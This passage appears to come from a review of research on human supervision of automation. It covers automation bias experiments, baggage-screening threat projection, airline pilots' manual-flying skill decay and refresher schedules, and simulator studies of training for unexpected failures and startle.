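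Each automated function therefore needs its own staged failures in training. The amount of training then depends on how many functions the automation has, how many ways each can fail, and how rarely it does. Bainbridge relied on general strategies for unforeseen failures, but these experiments give her little support, because practice with one kind of failure did not make people more careful in general.

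### Trust after a failure

Manzey and colleagues examined what happens when an aid works well again after failing. They divided 88 engineering students into four groups of 22. The aid gave every student a false diagnosis at the end of the session, after 5 or 20 correct ones in a row. Half the students had also received a false diagnosis at the start. *Misuse of automation*, published two years earlier by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, is a shorter account of the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

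Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (about 20%) followed the false diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once (about 5%). The difference is statistically significant but amounts to seven people, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 2 to 29 percentage points. In the break-even formula, the value of training is proportional to this kind of reduction, so the same programme could be well worth its cost or a waste of money, depending on the true reduction.

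The researchers expected two opposing processes. When the aid is right, people trust it more and check it less, which does no harm as long as it keeps working. When it fails, trust drops and checking increases. Students in the longer sessions rated their trust on a ten-point scale, and the ratings mostly followed this pattern, rising gradually while the aid worked and falling sharply after a single failure. Students needed about 20 correct diagnoses from the aid to regain their lost trust.

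Students who saw the aid fail once early on later opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% among the other students. The difference lasted through the session, even as their reported trust in the aid recovered. The students who saw the failure did not take measurably longer to verify each diagnosis.

The number of correct diagnoses before the false one made surprisingly little difference. Six students followed the false diagnosis after five correct ones and five followed it after 20, although more should have done so after 20 if reliable service quickly made people careless. Among students who had met an early failure, none followed the final false diagnosis after five correct ones and two did after 20. The lesson of the early failure may wear off, but two people are too few to tell.

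### Checking without noticing

Some people follow bad advice even after looking at the evidence against it. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary check and five had opened every reading they needed. Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation immediately and asked what the readings had been. Four of those five could not report them correctly, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

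The same paper includes an earlier experiment with 56 students, in which 42 used one of three aids and 14 diagnosed faults on their own. When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 followed it, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. Students who noticed the contradiction spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it kept to their normal pace. Requiring operators to check more would therefore help only some of them. The rest resemble the operators in Bainbridge's paper who copied figures into a log without taking them in.

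The experiment also supports spending the money on engineering. Students with an aid diagnosed almost all ordinary faults correctly, while those without one diagnosed about 91% correctly. When the aid was wrong, 57% of its users diagnosed the fault correctly, compared with 93% of the students working alone. If all wrong diagnoses are equally serious, these figures imply that the aid reduces errors overall as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five. A much more reliable aid would be worth having even if its users received no further training. Training could still reduce the remaining errors, but they would make up a smaller share of all diagnoses as the aid improved.

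### Reading the 2010 review

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, seems to contradict the results on training with failures. They concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They found both problems in experts as well as beginners, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

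The review drew on studies including the Berlin experiments of 2008, in which trainees still made many errors after hours of practice and an explicit warning. This is good evidence that practice and warnings are not enough, but weaker evidence that warnings achieve nothing, because the experiments had no unwarned group for comparison.

Studies of pilots support the claim that experience does not make people immune to inaccurate automated advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which pilots dealt with ice forming on an aircraft. Pilots with an automated aid made more correct decisions than unaided pilots when its advice was accurate, but fewer when it was inaccurate, even though they could feel movements of the aircraft that contradicted the aid. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action as well as describing the ice. The experiment did not test whether seeing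 the aid fail in training would have helped.

The review's wording does not rule out that such training can work. Simple practice means repeating the task, usually with automation that works, and an intervention can reduce a bias without preventing it. In the 88-student experiment, an early failure cut commission errors by about three-quarters, but two people still made one. Manzey co-wrote both the review and the later paper, which cites the review in support of its recommendation that designers of training consider giving operators experience of failures. The review gives good reason not to rely on lectures and warnings, but it is weak support for cutting training that exposes operators to failures.

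### Rare threats and planted ones

The aid in the Berlin experiments failed within a few hours at most. When targets are much rarer, people tend to miss a larger share of them, which visual search researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Screening baggage X-rays is a typical example, because hardly any passengers carry a bomb.

Part of the effect can come from a reasonable adjustment of the threshold at which a screener flags a bag. In signal detection theory, if a share p of bags contains a threat and the screener wants to make as few mistakes of either kind as possible, the best threshold is

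d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

where d′ again measures how clearly threats stand out from harmless contents. The second term grows as threats become rarer, so the screener demands stronger evidence. With a d′ of 2, the screener detects 84% of threats when half the bags contain one, 46% when a tenth do, and 10% when one in a hundred does. Nothing has happened to the screener's eyesight, skill or attention. Real screeners have good reason to regard a missed bomb as far worse than an unnecessary search, which lowers the threshold, but rarity still pushes it up.

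Training can help by making threats easier to recognise. In the same example, when one bag in a hundred contains a threat, raising d′ from 2 to 3 increases the share of threats detected from 10% to 49%. A manager can also lower the screeners' threshold for flagging a bag, either by persuading them to accept more false alarms or by making threats more common in their work.

Airports use the second method. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) describes threat image projection, in which software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of prohibited items into the images of real passengers' bags during normal screening. This resembles the planted errors that Yin and colleagues proposed for people who check AI output. The airport knows which images it altered, so it can also measure how often its screeners find the inserted threats.

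If screeners adjust their threshold to everything they see, raising the share of threats from one in a hundred to one in ten would raise detection in the example from 10% to 46%, but it would also increase false alarms from about one harmless bag in 2,000 to one in 56. It is hard to tell whether screeners react this way to real threats, because too few real bombs pass through an airport to measure the difference. The inserted images also come from a library, so if learning is as specific as it was in Berlin, practice with them may do little to help screeners detect an unfamiliar device.

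An experiment by Huegli and colleagues shows that qualified people can still miss a target when automation draws their attention elsewhere. The researchers tested 112 professional airport screeners with a simulated detection system that marked possible explosives with a red frame. In some images, the frame surrounded a harmless area while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag. The researchers had warned the screeners about this and given them 66 practice images with feedback, but the screeners still missed more knives when the frame was in the wrong place. Rarity cannot explain this, because 24% of the test images contained a threat. The experiment did not test whether inserted images work, and it cannot show whether the practice helped, because every screener received it.

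Bainbridge considered a similar remedy in 1983. She noted that people often suggest artificially raising the signal rate to keep operators attentive, but she warned against doing this with computer failures, because operators would then stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which performance was worse with a computer's help than without it, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

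Her objection mostly doesn't apply to inserted threats. The dangerous item appears to be in the bag and the X-ray machine appears to work normally, so the screener has no new reason to distrust the machine. The exception is a machine that also marks suspected explosives, because if it leaves an inserted bomb unmarked, it will seem to have missed a real one. In a control room, the test is harder to separate from the automation, because a false reading inserted into a running plant is itself a fault in the automation, and an operator who acts on it could cause a real accident.

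Staged failures in a simulator avoid that danger, although trainees may still trust the real system less afterwards. In the 88-student experiment, lower trust did no obvious harm, because students who had seen a failure checked the aid more fully without taking measurably longer. Frequent failures could still be harmful, since trust fell again after the second failure and no student experienced a third.

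### From the laboratory to the workplace

The experiments provide better evidence that automation failures during training can change behaviour than of how much they change it. Commission errors varied widely between studies that used versions of the same task. Among people with no earlier experience of a false diagnosis, about 20% followed one in the 88-student experiment, 43% in the 56-student experiment and 74% in the first experiment described here. The studies differed in the version of the aid, the faults and the preparation, so none of these figures can safely be used to estimate errors in a refinery.

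Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who operate such systems. They are more concerned that the experiments were short, because habits that develop over months or years at work had only hours to develop in the laboratory. After two hours with the most automated aid, students had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within its limits by hand, while students who had carried out the repairs themselves had improved. Diagnostic skill had not declined in any group. The researchers suspect that people lose more skill in real work than they did in these short sessions.

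The failures were also far more frequent than in a well-run plant, where an operator may wait years between them. In the first experiment, the aid mishandled three of the 14 test faults. In the 88-student experiment, the longest stretch without an aid failure covered only 20 faults and about two hours. Trainees were also tested on the day they were trained, so the experiments cannot show how soon they would need a refresher, which largely determines the cost of recurrent training.

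The experiments also varied the content of training, not the amount. In the first, both groups spent an hour practising with the aid on ten faults, and the only planned difference was whether the aid failed on two of them. A manager could add such failures to an existing simulator session at little cost. To find out whether operators need more hours of training as failures become rarer, researchers would have to vary both the hours and the failure rate, and test people months later.

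## Whether airline pilots' skills fade and practice preserves them

The students in the Berlin experiments supervised automation for a few hours, whereas airline pilots do it for decades. Pilots also differ widely in how often they fly by hand, so researchers can compare them. Those with more practice mostly fly better, at least in precision. Pilots seem to have more trouble navigating and diagnosing faults unaided, and it is less clear that their existing training helps with either.

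### Hand-flying and recent practice

Most of these studies test pilots on an instrument approach. Radio beams mark the path down to the runway, and two cockpit pointers show how far the aircraft has strayed from it, one sideways and one vertically. The autopilot can follow the beams, or a flight director can calculate the control movements and display them for the pilot to copy. Flying on raw data means using neither, so the pilot has to work out each correction from the basic instruments.

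Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 volunteer Boeing 737 pilots from a mainly short-haul airline. None had failed the licence check they had just taken. In a simulator, they flew a raw-data approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down, then had to abandon the landing and climb away because of low cloud. Examiners rated 78% as meeting the airline's desired standard and the other 22% as weaker but tolerable.

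The pilots had flown between zero and ten approaches by hand in the previous month, and those who had flown more held a steadier airspeed on the approach. Their total experience, which ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours, had no significant relationship with their performance. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between recent practice and variation in airspeed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences in how steadily pilots held their speed. This was the strongest of 12 significant relationships with recent practice that Ebbatson found among more than 70 measures. Chance alone would produce about four, so a few of the 12 may be spurious.

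Ebbatson expected a larger effect among long-haul pilots, who land much less often. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, the junior pilots in a two-person crew. The pilots' airline chose nearly all of them at random and scheduled the test as part of their duties, because volunteers might be unusually skilled. The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days and the first officers 16.6.

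After the autopilot and flight director failed in the simulator, the captains' average deviations from the ideal path were more than twice as large as the first officers'. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded the limits for a licence test. The difference in precision is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in how many exceeded the limits could be, as it involves only nine pilots (p = 0.07, Fisher's exact test).

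The captains were also 20 years older on average. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested four groups of pilots to separate the effect of practice from those of age and experience. The 126 pilots probably included many of the same 57. The table draws on the group descriptions in *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same data.

| Group | Pilots | Average age | Average total flying hours | Average landings in past 30 days |
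|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The two middle groups help separate the effects of age and recent practice, because the short-haul captains were older than the long-haul first officers but landed about seven times as often. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul was the best predictor of precision. Recent practice predicted precision better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

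All the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator, and all the long-haul pilots flew a simulator of the A340, an aircraft more than four times heavier. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but no pilot in the study flew both, so some of the difference between the groups may also come from the aircraft.

### Precision and safety

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about hand-flying. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and judged their skill in scanning the instruments and handling the controls mostly intact, if a little rusty. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. On raw-data approaches, one pilot strayed off the sideways beam and two off the vertical one, but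 they noticed quickly and broke off the approach. Pilots had more trouble when they were busy, missing 14 of 64 speed targets while climbing away by hand from an abandoned approach.

The 747 results conflict less with the Airbus results than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pointer reached the end of its scale, whereas the Airbus study used the licence limit, a smaller deviation of one dot on the scale. The 747-400 is a long-haul aircraft, so its pilots are best compared with the long-haul captains in the Airbus study, 26% of whom exceeded the licence limits. Two errors among 16 pilots are statistically compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 38%, which includes that 26%. Only two pilots in the 747 study practised on raw data, too few to show much about the effect of practice.

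The researchers also differ over how much precision matters. A pilot who drifts off the beam, notices and climbs away has flown imprecisely but safely. Some imprecision may be deliberate. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar distinguish pilots who constantly correct small errors from those who accept a small, steady offset to save effort. Long-haul pilots accepted a sideways offset more often than short-haul pilots (47% against 35%). However, these researchers had told everyone to fly as accurately as possible, and a preference for saving effort does not explain why some pilots exceeded the licence limits.

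Precise flying is also indirect evidence that a pilot has attention to spare, which matters more to safety than the precision itself. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), an airline captain argues that pilots who fly well on basic instruments need less attention to handle the aircraft and so have more for managing the situation. Ebbatson's examiners gave higher ratings to pilots who followed the beams smoothly, so the measurements broadly agree with expert judgement. But no study here measured how much a given loss of precision raises the chance of an accident, which the break-even calculation requires.

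In Gillen's own tests, pilots of large, mostly long-haul aircraft did no worse than pilots of smaller ones, even though they landed far less often. This complicates the comparison between short-haul and long-haul flying. Gillen had 30 US airline pilots fly five manoeuvres on raw data without a briefing, and a check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport licence. Average grades ranged from below 2.4 for a holding pattern to 3.2 for a take-off, although all the pilots had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could fly manoeuvres like these.

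With 12 pilots in one group and 18 in the other, and only five grades, Gillen could easily have missed a real difference. Landings may also be a poor measure of practice on raw data. A short-haul pilot who lands 16 times a month by following the flight director gets plenty of practice in moving the controls but little in working out the corrections. Casner and colleagues suspect that such flying does not keep instrument scanning sharp. If so, an airline that merely encourages its pilots to switch off the autopilot may preserve less fallback skill than it expects.

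### Navigation and fault-finding

Casner and colleagues found more serious problems when the 747 pilots had to think through a flight without help. A flight management computer normally stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg. The researchers asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons instead, a method all 16 had learned in basic training but no longer practised.

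Nearly all the pilots could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misjudged where to abandon the approach, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Four never set the course for the final approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

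The researchers then secretly disabled the system that normally announces instrument faults and made some instruments fail. When the pilot's own altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but the five who did not compare it with the other altimeters all left their assigned altitude. In total, 12 pilots ignored the flight director and followed the faulty altimeter. When a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the others had between four and 13.

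Noticing a fault was therefore easier than dealing with it. A louder alarm would have helped little with the altimeter, but training pilots to cross-check habitually might have helped a lot.

Existing training had not obviously built that habit. The seven pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues, citing their own earlier work, suggest that such sessions may cover only a few familiar failures. That would fit the Berlin experiments, where practice with one kind of failure did not protect students against another. But a comparison of seven pilots with nine could miss a substantial benefit, and it relies on the pilots' own accounts of their training.

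The researchers also tested whether pilots keep their navigation skills by following the computer's work. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot whether he or she was thinking about the flight or something else. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Because the study had so few pilots, the true correlation for navigation errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

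Wandering thoughts might weaken pilots' skills over the years, as the researchers propose, or they might only distract pilots during the test. More practice would help with lost skill, but inattention requires better monitoring, and Casner and colleagues doubt that people can do much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

### Whether practice causes the difference

The researchers tested working pilots once and compared those who had more practice with those who had less (a cross-sectional design), but did not control how much each pilot practised. The results show that practice and precision are correlated, but being skilled could be part of why some pilots practise more. Ebbatson notes that how often pilots fly by hand may depend on their attitude to it, and that confident, skilled pilots may do it more. He suggested following the same pilots over several years as they move to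 highly automated aircraft. The Airbus studies used randomly selected pilots, which guarded against volunteers being unusually good, but the airline had not assigned pilots to long-haul work at random.

Practice at work is also hard to separate from formal training. All 57 pilots in the study by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues had four simulator events a year, yet a quarter of the long-haul captains still exceeded the licence limits. The researchers attribute the gap between these captains and the first officers to everyday flying. But the captains' last two simulator sessions had focused on command decisions, while the first officers had reportedly practised flying by hand. Part of the gap may therefore come from the content of the sessions, which the airline could change without adding hours.

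The tests also made takeover easier than it may be on real flights. Ebbatson told his pilots beforehand that the automation would not be available, so his test measured how well they could fly by hand but not how well they could handle an unexpected takeover.

### How quickly skills fade

Experiments on skill retention give stronger evidence about cause because researchers choose how long people go without practice. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019) reviewed several dozen of these experiments, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. People generally lost more skill after longer gaps, but some skills lasted much better than others.

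Control skills tended to last well. In a 1962 experiment, people kept almost all their ability at a complex tracking task, continuously steering a marker onto a target, and got worse only after 14 months. In a 1972 experiment on simulated space flight, Sitterley and Berge found that control skill declined moderately over three months without practice, while memory for procedures was much worse after only one month. An older study of instrument flying found a similar pattern after four months, and the 747 pilots' results also fit this pattern.

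People do not always forget procedures so quickly. Gawron describes a 1978 experiment in which people learned to run a conveyor-belt painting process with 83 steps and 24 settings, and showed no significant loss after 70 days. Prophet concluded in a 1976 review that skill in control tasks and skill in procedures fade similarly once researchers allow for how well the steps are organised. A refinery might therefore preserve some skills by ordering its procedures more clearly instead of rehearsing them more often.

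The rate at which operators lose skill can help estimate how often they need refreshers. Gawron cites a 1975 study in which 200 soldiers scored 18% to 26% lower six weeks after basic training. Suppose an operator loses 20% in six weeks. If the operator keeps losing the same proportion every six weeks, the share of skill left after t weeks is 0.8^(t/6). If the proportion lost shrinks over time instead, the share might be (1 + t)^(−0.1147), which also gives 80% at six weeks.

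| Weeks without practice | Skill left at a constant rate of loss | Skill left if forgetting slows |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 80% | 80% |
| 13 | 62% | 74% |
| 26 | 38% | 69% |
| 52 | 14% | 63% |

If operators must keep at least 70% of their original skill, they need a refresher about every 10 weeks under the first curve and about every 21 weeks under the second. Both figures assume that a refresher restores the full skill and that people forget equally fast afterwards. An employer who tests people only once, six weeks after training, cannot tell which schedule is right. Some evidence favours the second curve. In a small study of simulated aircraft carrier landings, naval aviators who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than current ones, but those who had not flown for two years did no worse than those who had not flown for one.

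How often operators need practice does not depend on how often the automation fails. Suppose they need it every 10 weeks, about five times a year. If real failures provide four of those sessions at useful times, one refresher a year is enough. If failures happen only once a year, operators need four refreshers, and if failures happen once a decade, they need five in most years. Making the automation a hundred times more reliable than that would not raise the number above five.

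So under a performance floor, Bainbridge's claim about training hours per operator holds only up to a point. As a system becomes more reliable, hours must rise to replace the practice that real failures provided, but they level off once failures are too rare to provide useful practice. A system that fails once a century needs about as much refresher training as one that fails once a decade, if the skills and the required standard are the same. Many faults have long been too rare to give airline pilots useful practice. How often pilots fly by hand on ordinary days still varies, but that depends more on how much they use the automation than on how often it fails.

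### Which refreshers work

Refresher training can be fairly short. A 1972 review that Gawron cites found that people typically regained their former level in less than half the trials they had needed to learn the task. In a 1971 study of lapsed skills, commercial pilots became proficient again after 25 minutes of ground instruction and an hour and a half in the air.

Training equipment does not always have to be realistic. In a 1969 experiment, 60 army trainees learned a procedure on either a fully working missile launch panel, an unpowered one or a reproduction. All three groups retained the procedure equally well and needed similar amounts of retraining. In 1974, Sitterley tested people on landing a simulated space vehicle after four months. Those who had rehearsed with static displays had no significant loss of skill and no crash landings. These results support Bainbridge's case for simple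 simulators, although she made an exception for fast, accurate reactions.

The best kind of rehearsal depends on the task. In two 1963 experiments, people retained a tracking skill best by rehearsing the whole task, and a procedure best by rehearsing parts of it. Rehearsal also helped less as initial training increased, and it made no difference to people who had trained for ten days. Thorough initial training can therefore replace some refreshers, at least over the short gaps in these experiments. In another study, refresher training improved soldiers' performance on some tasks but not others, so employers cannot assume that a course works for every skill it covers.

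Periodic practice may still be a poor substitute for doing the job. A 1967 comparison of 176 military pilots found that those who flew only to stay proficient had more weaknesses than those with regular flying duties, and the gap was larger after two years. The pilots were not randomly assigned to these roles, so other differences may have contributed. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that airlines let long-haul pilots fly some short-haul routes. This would give them more practice without more simulator hours, but it would not give them experience of rare faults.

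The alternative is to let skills fade and retrain people when the skills are needed. A 1973 survey of army aviators suggested that excusing them from flying and giving them a refresher later would produce better-qualified aviators at lower cost than keeping them in regular practice. That may suit an aviator who has a few weeks' notice before returning from a desk job, but an airline pilot whose autopilot disconnects on the approach has no time for a refresher before landing.

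## Simulator experiments on unexpected failures

Pilots who have kept their skills still have to recognise when to use them. Recurrent training gives them little practice at this if they know which emergency the instructor is about to stage. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) expect this lack of practice to matter more in future. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, they argue that unexpected events will probably become rarer and less alike as automation improves, and that no airline can train its pilots for each one.

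Suppose, using invented figures, that an airline's automation fails 100 times a year, 90 times in ways listed in its training and ten times in ways nobody has listed. Engineers then eliminate 95% of the listed failures, which they understand best, and none of the others. That leaves 14.5 failures a year, of which ten, or 69%, are unlisted. Pilots would need their drills for listed failures a twentieth as often, but would need to diagnose unfamiliar failures as often as before. The real shift would be smaller, because measures such as backup equipment also protect against some failures that nobody foresaw. Hancock and colleagues also predict this shift rather than report a measured trend.

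### Known emergencies in unfamiliar forms

Before their study of hand-flying, Casner, Geven and Williams tested how 18 active Boeing 747 pilots handled familiar emergencies in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly to each emergency when it happened just as they had practised it in training. When the same emergencies happened in different circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

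According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023), the three emergencies were a stall, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and an engine failure on take-off. Pilots took longer to respond and followed the correct procedures less closely when the emergencies were unexpected.

Skill decay cannot easily explain these errors, because the same pilots performed well when they knew what was coming. More practice of the familiar drill would probably have helped little, since nobody was getting it wrong. The result also raises a problem for the idea of a performance floor, because an examiner who used only the familiar versions would have passed all 18 pilots. Licence checks rely on standard scenarios, which makes them fair but predictable, so a regulator can enforce a floor for years without learning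 whether pilots would meet it in a real emergency.

Geven's explanation was that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and ordinary drills don't teach this. Casner advised trainers to vary the exercises and sometimes surprise pilots. The experiment showed a weakness in predictable training but did not test whether varied training would correct it.

### Predictable and varied practice

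Researchers at Delft University of Technology and TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested varied training on 20 airline pilots in an experiment published in 2018. Their simulator behaved like a light aircraft with two propeller engines, a type largely unfamiliar to the pilots. When one engine fails, the thrust of the other makes the aircraft turn and roll. The pilot can counter this with the rudder and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll. Below about 80 knots, these controls are too weak, and adding power makes the roll worse.

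Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs, ten with an engine failure and four with a rudder fault. The ten pilots in the predictable group heard in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each kind of failure several times before moving on to the next. The ten in the varied group heard only that something would fail, and the instructor explained the fault only after they had faced it once. The experimenters also varied which engine failed, the timing and the wind for this group, and mixed the kinds of failure. Both groups spent about 30 minutes at the controls.

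In the main test, the right engine gradually lost 60% of its thrust during take-off from a different airport, and the rudder later lost 80% of its effectiveness. The pilots had practised with each kind of fault, but never both together, and nobody had taught them how to land in that condition. They could keep their speed high, approach steeply with little power, or reduce power on the good engine.

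| Measure in the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
| Time taken to name the engine failure | 22.0 seconds | 20.5 seconds |
| Ease of understanding the faults, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 3.10 |

The groups' success rates differ by 70 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 27 to 87. Even 27 points would be a large improvement from half an hour of practice. Three pilots in the varied group had lost roll control during practice and might have learned from the fright, but the difference in landings was still statistically significant when the researchers excluded them.

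Pilots in the varied group did better because of how they handled the aircraft after the engine failure, although they were no quicker to name it. This suggests they had learned how thrust, speed and control affect one another, as well as what an engine failure looks like. The experiment cannot show whether hiding the fault, changing the details or mixing the failures helped most, because the varied group received all three.

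The researchers also used two control tests to check whether the groups differed in other ways. In one, the pilots had to land in a crosswind without a rudder, before and after practice. Both groups improved at handling the controls, with no significant difference between them. In the other, the airspeed indicator showed a false, steadily falling speed after take-off, a fault neither group had practised for. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to name the fault and the predictable group took 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

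The researchers had expected no difference on the airspeed fault, so the result strengthens their case that the varied group was not simply more skilled or calmer. It also suggests the benefit may be limited, because varied practice with engines and rudders helped pilots with a new combination of engine and rudder faults but did not clearly help them with a faulty instrument. With so few pilots, however, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from the varied group being 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster. The experiment therefore supports Bainbridge's preference for general strategies only within a family of related failures.

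### Why recognition takes time

A practised response is useful only if the pilot recognises that the situation calls for it. The pilot has to notice a change, work out its cause, choose a response and carry it out. An instructor who announces an engine failure has already done the first three steps, so the trainee practises only the last.

Varying the simulated failures makes trainees identify the fault themselves. If the left engine always fails just as the aircraft leaves the ground, a pilot may learn to press the right rudder pedal at that moment without looking for the cause. When the engine, timing and wind change, the pilot has to find the signs that identify the fault in any conditions. Mixing different faults also keeps pilots from assuming that the last solution will work again, so they get into the habit of diagnosing before they act.

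Outside the simulator, startle and surprise can interrupt this process. Startle is a rapid bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise is a reaction to events that do not match what a person expected. Someone can be startled by a loud noise despite a warning, or surprised when an expected signal does not appear. *Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that separates the two reactions and shows how they interact.

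Diarra and colleagues report that the startle reflex begins within about 14 milliseconds. It can disrupt simple movements for three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. Surprise lasts longer when events differ more from what the pilot expected, because the pilot has to work out a new explanation. Pilots in the Delft test with the false airspeed took about two minutes to name the fault, even though nothing loud or violent happened.

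Stress makes it harder to find that new explanation. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, a 2024 paper on a method for managing these reactions, describes how attention narrows as people try to confirm their first, mistaken reading. A pilot who believes the aircraft is slowing may keep staring at the faulty speed display instead of comparing it with other instruments. Landman, Groen and colleagues write in *Keep Calm and Reframe*, a summary of their research, that even a minor surprise can lead pilots to act on reflex rather than analysis.

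Surprise also appears to be more common than startle. Diarra and colleagues cite an analysis of reports to a US aviation incident database from 1994 to 2013, in which 902 reports involved surprise and 134 involved startle. People use the two words loosely, so the ratio is rough, but training pilots only to handle a sudden shock would probably miss many of the events that confuse them.

### A short course for startled crews

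Gillen, the airline captain who had tested pilots' basic instrument flying, tried to help crews through the period of impaired thinking. The Flight Safety Foundation (2017) describes his experiment with 40 two-pilot crews, all volunteers from a major US airline. About half the crews received a briefing and one hour of simulator practice. These crews learned to point the nose at the horizon, set power to 80% and level the wings before analysing the problem and deciding what to do. The first three steps are the kind of automatic response that Bainbridge recommended for gaining time.

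Each crew then flew one of two scenarios. In the high-altitude scenario, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automatic flight system stopped working and a stall warning appeared briefly. In the low-altitude scenario, bad weather delayed the landing, fuel was limited, and a landing-gear warning forced the crew to abandon the approach. Crews received grades from 1 to 5, where 3 met the standard for an airline transport licence.

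| Scenario | Trained crews' average grade | Untrained crews' average grade |
|---|---|---|
| High altitude | 3.72 (11 crews) | 2.67 (9 crews) |
| Low altitude | 3.70 (10 crews) | 2.60 (10 crews) |

Training raised the average grade by about one point in each scenario, with rough 95% confidence intervals from 0.4 to 1.7 at high altitude and 0.4 to 1.8 at low altitude. This moved the average crew from just below the licence standard to comfortably above it.

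But every crew eventually recovered, trained or not, and none put the aircraft into an undesired state. In the break-even formula, the benefit of training depends on how much it raises the chance of recovery, and here it produced no measurable increase. A manager therefore cannot convert the higher grades into a number of accidents avoided. The course might still prevent some accidents, because although all 19 untrained crews recovered, the true failure rate without training could be as high as about 15%.

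Trained crews learned the new procedure and spent an extra hour in the simulator, while untrained crews did neither, so an ordinary hour of recurrent training might have produced some of the same improvement. Gillen found that identifying the problem was the most important factor in success at high altitude, and the extra hour may have helped partly by giving crews more practice at that.

### Letting a stall develop

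Pilots need to have experienced the warning signs of an emergency to recognise one as it develops, but trainers disagree about how to provide that experience. They disagree most about stalls, which became a required part of airline simulator training after two fatal crashes in 2009. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover. Trainees who fly into the stall themselves can learn how an approaching stall looks and feels. But they also have to ignore alarms that they should normally act on, and some instructors fear that this will become a habit in real flights.

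In *Negative transfer of training*, a TNO report published by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Landman, Mol and colleagues (2022) tested this fear on 40 pilots from one company. *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023) is a shorter account of the same experiment. In about 30 minutes of practice, the 20 pilots in the dynamic group slowed the simulated aircraft past earlier warnings until it stalled or nearly did. The 20 in the freeze group started from a paused simulation and had to recover as soon as it began to move. To limit surprise, the instructor told them beforehand how serious the situation would be and let them study the instruments.

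After practice, all the pilots faced an unannounced stall when a gust of wind struck during a climb. The dynamic group began to lower the nose after 2.36 seconds on average and the freeze group after 2.49 seconds, although the researchers had expected the dynamic group to react more slowly. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.5 seconds faster to 0.2 seconds slower for the dynamic group. This null result makes a long delay in the dynamic group unlikely, at least on the day of training.

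The groups also did not differ significantly in how many control corrections they made, how much height they lost or how they responded to a false stall warning. In another test, pilots received a warning that the aircraft was approaching high ground, and one pilot in each group flew into the terrain.

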